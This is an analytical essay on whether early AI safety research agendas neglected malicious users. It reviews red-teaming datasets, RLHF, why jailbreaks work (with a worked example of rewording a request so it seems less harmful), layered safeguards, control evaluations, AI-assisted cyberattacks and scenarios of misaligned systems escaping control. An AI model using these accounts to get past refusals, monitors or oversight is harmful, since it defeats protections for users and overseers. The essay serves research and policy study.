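Knowing which worries came true makes it easy to judge these researchers unfairly. Solaiman and colleagues' remark about malicious prompts, which now looks prophetic, comes from a long report that covers many other dangers. Weidinger and colleagues described 21 risks in 2021. If each had only a one-in-ten chance of becoming a serious problem within a few years, and the chances were independent, the probability that at least one would was $1-0.9^{21}$, or about 89%. A long enough list will nearly always contain something that later looks like foresight. The passages where researchers acted on a worry, as Xu and colleagues did, matter more.

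Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI, looking back on its staged release of GPT-2, argued that its fears about misuse had been overblown. OpenAI attributed this partly to staff who had expected human-level AI to arrive in one sudden leap and therefore treated weak systems with more caution than seemed warranted. Miles Brundage, who had worked on the release, accused the company of rewriting its history.

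Both sides were arguing about current policy, so the 2019 documents are a better guide. They name specific groups who might misuse GPT-2 and report what those groups were saying online. OpenAI's staff may also have wanted to practise for something bigger, but it would be odd to do that much research on misuse just for practice.

People who expected in 2020 that robustness was on its way had some evidence for it. A chart in Carlini's talk shows that the best defences for one standard image dataset had improved roughly steadily up to that year, and Carlini was fairly optimistic on seeing it. Extending the trend would have put accuracy under attack at around 90% a few years later, but progress levelled off.

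By mid-2020, a careful reader could have known that people like to provoke chatbots, that a company was renting out a model that could write almost anything, and that the company's own staff expected malicious prompts. The reader could not have foreseen that within about two and a half years a company would train such a model to refuse requests and then open it to everyone. The evidence available at the time seems enough to justify including malicious users in a research agenda, with at least one experiment, but not enough to show that they belonged at the top of it.

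Hendrycks and colleagues argued in 2021 for starting safety research before the evidence is in. They noted that the internet's designers had built it as an academic tool without safety or security in mind, and that decades of patches had still not made up for that. They also cited an estimate that people make about 75% of the decisions most critical to a system's safety early in its development. On this view, researchers should have studied how people talk a model out of refusing before any company sold a model that refused. But the same argument applies to every other risk in every other agenda, and there were never enough researchers to start early on all of them.

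## Did events after 2022 show that the weighting was wrong?

Events after 2022 showed that leaving out malicious users was a mistake, but not that more research on them would have solved the problem. Once assistants were public, people attacked them constantly, and alignment researchers began training models on deliberate attacks. Jailbreaks still worked in 2026. Attacks on image classifiers had also still worked after a decade of research, so studying jailbreaks earlier might have achieved little.

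### Attacks become training data

In December 2021, Askell and colleagues at Anthropic did not report any attempt to break their assistant. Four months later, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) described how the company used such attempts in training. Paid online workers did two tasks. In one, they asked a model for help and picked the better of two replies. In the other, they tried to provoke it, for example by asking for help with a bank robbery, and picked the worse reply. The researchers used these choices to train a preference model to score replies, much like the reward model that Leike and colleagues had proposed in 2018. They then trained the assistant to write replies that scored well. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

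In the first batch of data, 42,000 of the 86,000 comparisons came from attacks. That is a large share for a subject that *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had barely mentioned, and two of that paper's authors also worked on this project. Attacks supplied only about 2,000 of the 54,000 comparisons in the second batch and none of the 22,000 in the third.

Bai and colleagues found that a preference model trained mainly on helpfulness did much worse than chance at recognising the less harmful reply, and one trained mainly on harmlessness did much worse than chance at recognising the more helpful reply. Assistants trained only to be helpful were far easier to provoke into harmful replies than those trained to be both helpful and harmless. These results support the objection to intent alignment that the fraudulent roof-repair letters illustrated.

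In the attack data, the workers always chose the worse reply, so their conversations got worse, and the model learned what to avoid but rarely saw a harmful request handled well. Bai and colleagues compare this missing skill to a hostage negotiator's.

They also tried the kind of anomaly detector that Hendrycks and colleagues had called for in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*. It measured how far the model's internal representation of a message was from those of ordinary requests for help. Given one harmful message and one ordinary one, the detector rated the harmful one as more unusual about 85% of the time. This rose to 94% after the detector had seen ten harmful examples. But the people who wrote the harmful messages were trying to provoke an assistant and didn't know about a detector, so it would probably do worse against someone trying to evade it.

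Bai and colleagues wrote that they had essentially studied their models' average behaviour and had not addressed the worst case.

### 38,961 attacks

Later in 2022, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues examined the attacks themselves in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*. They had 324 workers in the United States make 38,961 attempts to get an assistant to say harmful things. The assistant used one of four types of model, each in three sizes (2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters), and the workers didn't know which one they were talking to.

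| Type of model | How it worked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Saw one example conversation before the user's message | No clear change with size |
| Prompted | Saw 14 polite example conversations | No clear change with size, and little harder to break than the plain model |
| Rejection sampling | Wrote 16 replies and showed the 2 that a preference model scored as least harmful | Hardest to break overall, with no clear change with size |
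| RLHF | Had trained to score well with a preference model | Better harmlessness scores as size increased |

The prompted model used the method that Askell and colleagues had tested in 2021, a prompt containing 14 conversations. The prompt had made large models less toxic on their fixed tests, but it made no discernible difference against people who could choose their own words and respond to the model's answers. Ganguli and colleagues found this surprising and suggested that the sentence openings in the earlier toxicity test were less adversarial than a live conversation. The 2021 agenda missed this weakness because it did not have anyone attack its assistant.

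The result for RLHF is less solid than it looks. Ganguli and colleagues measured success in two ways. After each conversation, the attackers rated their own success from 0 to 4, and these ratings showed no clear trend with size for any type of model. The trend appears only in the second measure, which takes the worst score in the conversation:

$$\min_i\; h(a_i \mid \text{the conversation so far}),$$

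where $a_i$ is the assistant's $i$-th reply and $h$ is the harmlessness score that a preference model gives it. RLHF trains a model to raise scores of this kind. A larger model may therefore have become harder to provoke, or it may only have become better at pleasing the scorer.

The human ratings weren't very reliable either. When reviewers rated 1,000 of the conversations again, agreement was low, at 0.32 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Rejection sampling did well on both measures, but Ganguli and colleagues thought it was often harmless because it was evasive.

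The dataset of 38,961 attacks had large gaps, and about 50 people made roughly 80% of the attacks. Anthropic staff, testing informally, found successful types of attack that were missing from it. None of the workers asked for malicious code, although the models had trained partly on code. Such requests would become a major concern within a few years. Ganguli and colleagues also couldn't tell whether the workers knew enough chemistry to judge an answer about making drugs or bombs. Among the common kinds of attack, requests for help with lying, cheating and similar behaviour, which would include the roof letters, succeeded relatively often.

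When ChatGPT was released in November 2022, its users began trying to get harmful output from it without pay, as Anthropic had paid workers to do with its own models. They needed few resources. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (Williams-King, Le and colleagues, 2025) observes that even bloggers could find jailbreaks and keep their lists up to date. One short, simple instruction, discovered before ChatGPT's release, could override the developer's standing instructions on OpenAI's leading models from September 2022 to July 2024.

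### Old names for the causes

The best-known analysis of why jailbreaks work, *Jailbroken* (2023), gives two causes, and each resembles a problem on the old agendas.

One cause is competition between objectives. Developers train an assistant to be helpful and also to be safe, and a user can set these aims against each other. Suppose that complying with a request seems $g$ points more helpful to the model than refusing, and $k$ points more harmful. The model complies if

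$$g > k.$$

The model refuses when $g$ is 4 and $k$ is 6. If the user rewords the request so that $k$ appears to be 3, the model complies, although the user's purpose hasn't changed. A developer could raise $k$ for every request, but the model would then refuse honest users too. This is much like a misaligned objective, since the model can score well on the measure it learned without doing what the developer wanted.

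The other cause is that safety training covers too little. A model learns language and reasoning from vast amounts of text, but learns to refuse from far fewer examples. So it can understand many requests that its safety training didn't prepare it for, much as a cleaning robot trained in factories can end up in an office it wasn't trained for.

*A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls this account a prominent hypothesis and adds that researchers still don't understand well why particular safeguards fail. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports new evidence for the second cause, showing that techniques a model resisted one at a time could succeed in combination. This is a problem for developers who fix jailbreaks one at a time, because a model trained against 40 techniques could still be vulnerable to some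 of the 780 possible pairs.

If this account is right, the old agendas did cover the causes of jailbreaks, and complete solutions to misaligned objectives and distributional shift would have left little to do about them. But nobody expected complete solutions, and a partial one helps much less against a person who adapts to the model than against a change in surroundings that does not depend on the model.

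Suppose one wording in 200 gets past a model's refusals, and better training reduces this to one in 400. Accidental failures fall by half. Someone who tries wordings at random until one works will need about 400 attempts instead of 200, which may take one more evening. Skilled attackers will need fewer, because they can use each refusal to guess what to try next.

Human persistence still matters in practice. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) reports that people are better at jailbreaking language models than the best automated attacks. An agenda that relied on programs to search for failures, as some did in 2018, would have missed part of the problem.

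### How well models resist

It is hard to tell how robust current assistants are. Researchers testing a defence for an image classifier could check the test itself by letting the attacker change a picture without limit. That attacker can always win, if necessary by swapping in another picture, so if the attack fails, the test must contain a mistake. Schwinn and colleagues point out that this check doesn't work for language models, because automated attacks on them often fail even without limits unless people put in considerable work. If a model withstands an automated attack, the model may be robust or the attack may have been poor.

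Researchers also disagree about what counts as a successful attack. Many use another language model to judge whether an attack succeeded, and Schwinn and colleagues cite evidence that these judges are often only slightly more accurate than guessing. Some tests count reciting a copyrighted text as a failure of robustness, even when the model's developers never tried to prevent it.

The available evidence is discouraging. Williams-King and colleagues cite a comparison of nine attacks and four defences that found the defences generally ineffective. They attribute this to a difference in effort, since one person may devise a new attack in a little time, while a new defence usually requires more model training.

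Google DeepMind, which sells access to its own models, is no more optimistic. Shah and colleagues, writing for the company in 2025, conclude that it might not be possible to make a model totally robust to jailbreaks. They cite research showing that refusal training works mostly by changing the first few words of a reply, and preliminary evidence that one family of jailbreaks works better on larger models.

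They therefore want several safeguards around the model, such as programs that check for suspicious requests and limits on who may use dangerous abilities. If two safeguards each stop 90% of attacks and fail independently, one attack in 100 gets through. If both miss the same attacks, one in ten gets through. Shah and colleagues expect the failures to be only partly related, but note that research on one such combination hadn't measured the benefit. A malicious user will look for attacks that both safeguards miss, which probably moves the true figure from one in 100 towards one in ten.

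### Attackers who don't need a jailbreak

Cybercrime provides the clearest record of how much harm malicious users have done, partly because governments monitor it. In January 2024, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre judged that AI's effect on cyber threats was uneven, with some groups gaining more than others. In May 2025, the centre thought it unlikely that anyone would fully automate an advanced attack by 2027, and expected skilled people to stay involved.

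Later in 2025, Anthropic disclosed that it had disrupted a spying campaign carried out largely by autonomous AI. According to Insurance Business' *Anthropic AI used in state backed hacking*, the company attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which used Anthropic's programming assistant, Claude Code, to find weaknesses and collect passwords and other credentials. Earlier misuse researchers had usually pictured states building their own AI systems or stealing them, but these hackers were malicious users in the ordinary sense because they used a company's product.

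By mid-2026, less skilled criminals were benefiting too. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) describes an extortion attack in which an AI agent rewrote its attack code in 31 seconds and carried on. A security specialist told Axios that someone with no experience of such attacks might be able to do the same. But the attack was clumsy. The agent encrypted the victim's data in a way that didn't allow recovery, and it may have invented the address for the ransom payment, which would have made the ransom impossible to collect.

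In November 2026, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026) reports that the agency attributed the rise to attackers combining hacking software, originally meant for testing defences, with cheap open models or with access bought from illegal resellers. The attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, and the tools gave them no ability that a typical attacker lacked before, but the speed, scale, persistence and cost of the attacks had changed.

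This is good evidence that misuse deserved attention, but weaker evidence that jailbreaks did. A criminal who downloads an open model can retrain it not to refuse, so they don't need to jailbreak it. An illegal reseller gets around the provider's control over who can use the model, though the model may still refuse some requests. Shah and colleagues make the related point that if one developer protects its models and another doesn't, attackers can switch to the unprotected ones.

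### Where newer agendas put the problem

Shah and colleagues' *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* is a research agenda with two main subjects, misuse (about 14 pages) and misalignment (about 38). Under its plan for misuse, the developer first tests whether a model could help someone do severe harm, meaning harm on a scale that matters to humanity as a whole. If it could, the developer adds safeguards and has a red team try to break them. Real attackers may put in more effort than the red team, so the red team gets advantages such as full knowledge of the defences.

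The agenda also applies its work on malicious users to misaligned models. In an ordinary misuse test, the red team plays a hostile customer. In what Shah and colleagues call a control evaluation, the red team prompts or retrains the model to attempt harm, and the developer checks whether the surrounding safeguards hold. The older agendas had mostly treated misuse and misalignment as separate subjects, so time spent on one seemed to be taken from the other. To the extent that the same tests serve both, the trade-off was smaller than it seemed.

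A survey from the same period suggests that experts cared more about detecting dangerous abilities than stopping jailbreaks. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked researchers to rate technical problems from 1 to 5 for importance and for tractability, meaning how much progress 10 million dollars could buy in two years. They ranked the 76 problems with enough ratings by multiplying each problem's two average scores.

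| Problem | Importance | Tractability | Product | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 | 2 |
| Testing for deception, scheming and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 | 3 |
| Testing for hacking ability | 4.50 | 4.25 | 19.13 | 5 |
| Access control and protected interfaces | 4.75 | 2.75 | 13.06 | 44 |
| Defence against jailbreaks and similar attacks | 3.75 | 3.25 | 12.19 | 51 |
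| Robustness to small changes in inputs | 3.25 | 3.00 | 9.75 | 65 |

Two of the top five problems concern abilities that malicious people could use, so the experts took misuse seriously. But a test that finds a dangerous ability doesn't stop anyone from using it, and the experts were less hopeful about work that might prevent such use.

These rankings are fragile. Of 515 people invited, 53 took part, and only four of them rated defence against jailbreaks. If one of those four had scored it one point higher on both scales, its product would have been 14, and it would have risen from 51st to joint 37th. The survey also defined importance by harms that kill more than 100 people or cost more than 10 billion dollars, so jailbreaks that help with thousands of small frauds would barely count.

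### Would an earlier start have helped?

The first argument against the old weighting is that security takes a long time to develop. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, a 2023 essay from FAR.AI, compares robustness to cryptography, where people spent decades breaking each other's ciphers. A standard introduced in 1975 was broken in 1999, while its successor, adopted in 2001, is still secure in practice as far as anyone knows. If robust AI also needs decades of failed attempts, researchers should have started well before the public had AI systems to attack. FAR.AI estimated a 20% chance that the problem would be solved before transformative AI (AI that changes the world on a very large scale), a 45% chance that it would be solved afterwards, and a 35% chance that it would never be solved.

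FAR.AI's main argument is about alignment. Most plans for aligning a powerful system use other models as helpers, for instance to score its behaviour during training. The main system then has an incentive to find inputs that fool the helper, just as a jailbreaker does with an assistant. Bai and colleagues had found that their preference model, one such helper, strongly preferred a confident answer about American elections that contained subtle errors to an honest admission of ignorance. That failure appeared without an adversary searching for it, whereas a system in training does in effect search for such failures, because it gains from every mistake in the scoring.

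Greater skill may not protect an AI helper from being exploited. FAR.AI's researchers trained a program to beat KataGo, which plays the board game Go better than any human. Their program used less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, yet won 97% of its games against a superhuman version. KataGo's designers had a strong reason to make it hard to exploit, because Go is a contest.

This argument shows that alignment researchers needed robustness for their own purposes, but it gives less support to the view that they should have studied malicious users. FAR.AI worried most about the helper systems, and thought that an aligned main system would not necessarily be dangerous if outsiders could exploit it. It did not recommend simply doing more of the usual robustness research, which had already attracted many people and produced modest progress. It was more excited about alignment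 methods that would still work if the helpers had flaws.

The main reason to doubt that more effort would have helped is Nicholas Carlini's account, in *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, of years of breaking one published defence after another. Even the defences that held up achieved little. According to FAR.AI, one of the best defences of 2022 could guarantee correct answers on only 54.6% of a standard set of pictures when an attacker made changes too small to see. In 2012, a much simpler network had got 62% right on unaltered pictures. If the early agendas had led more researchers to work on defences, those researchers might well have produced more that were later broken.

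Schwinn and colleagues interpret the same history differently, attributing much of the failure to researchers who chased better benchmark scores without testing their defences properly. They note that many defences fell to standard attacks that predated them. Carlini said that he could tell within two days whether a defence for images worked, but that he didn't think anyone could do that for a language model. An agenda in 2018 or 2020 could have asked for reliable ways to measure whether a model keeps refusing. That would probably have been more useful than asking for another defence, and it wouldn't have required solving adversarial examples first.

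Carlini also gave alignment researchers a reason to care about attackers. If someone trying hard can't get a model to do something terrible, the model is very unlikely to do it by chance. Attacks therefore give a rough estimate of a model's worst behavior, including failures that nobody intends.

In practice, the delay was fairly short. Ganguli and colleagues say their method most resembles the dialogue experiments of Xu and colleagues and of Thoppilan and colleagues. Xu and colleagues published theirs in October 2020, and Anthropic was using attacks in training by April 2022, a year and a half later. During that time, few people could talk to a model that refused anything. Researchers quickly added malicious users to their work once they had an assistant worth attacking, but they couldn't quickly produce one that withstood the attacks.

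The early harms were also small enough for developers to learn from. Shah and colleagues argue that developers can handle most risks by releasing a technology in stages and adding protections as problems appear, and that only severe harms require precautions in advance. By that standard, the language models of 2019 or 2020 needed few precautions against misuse because they could do little. That argument weakens as models improve. Boston 25 News' *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks* reports that the NCSC expects such attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure by 2028, though the agency still thinks AI is more likely to scale up existing methods than to find new weaknesses.

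Shah and colleagues' exception for severe harms also supports putting misalignment first. A company can ban a fraudster and repair a model after the first complaints, but it may have no chance to correct a powerful system with the wrong goals once that system escapes human control. People who expected that danger had a sound reason to prioritize it over harms they could observe and correct.
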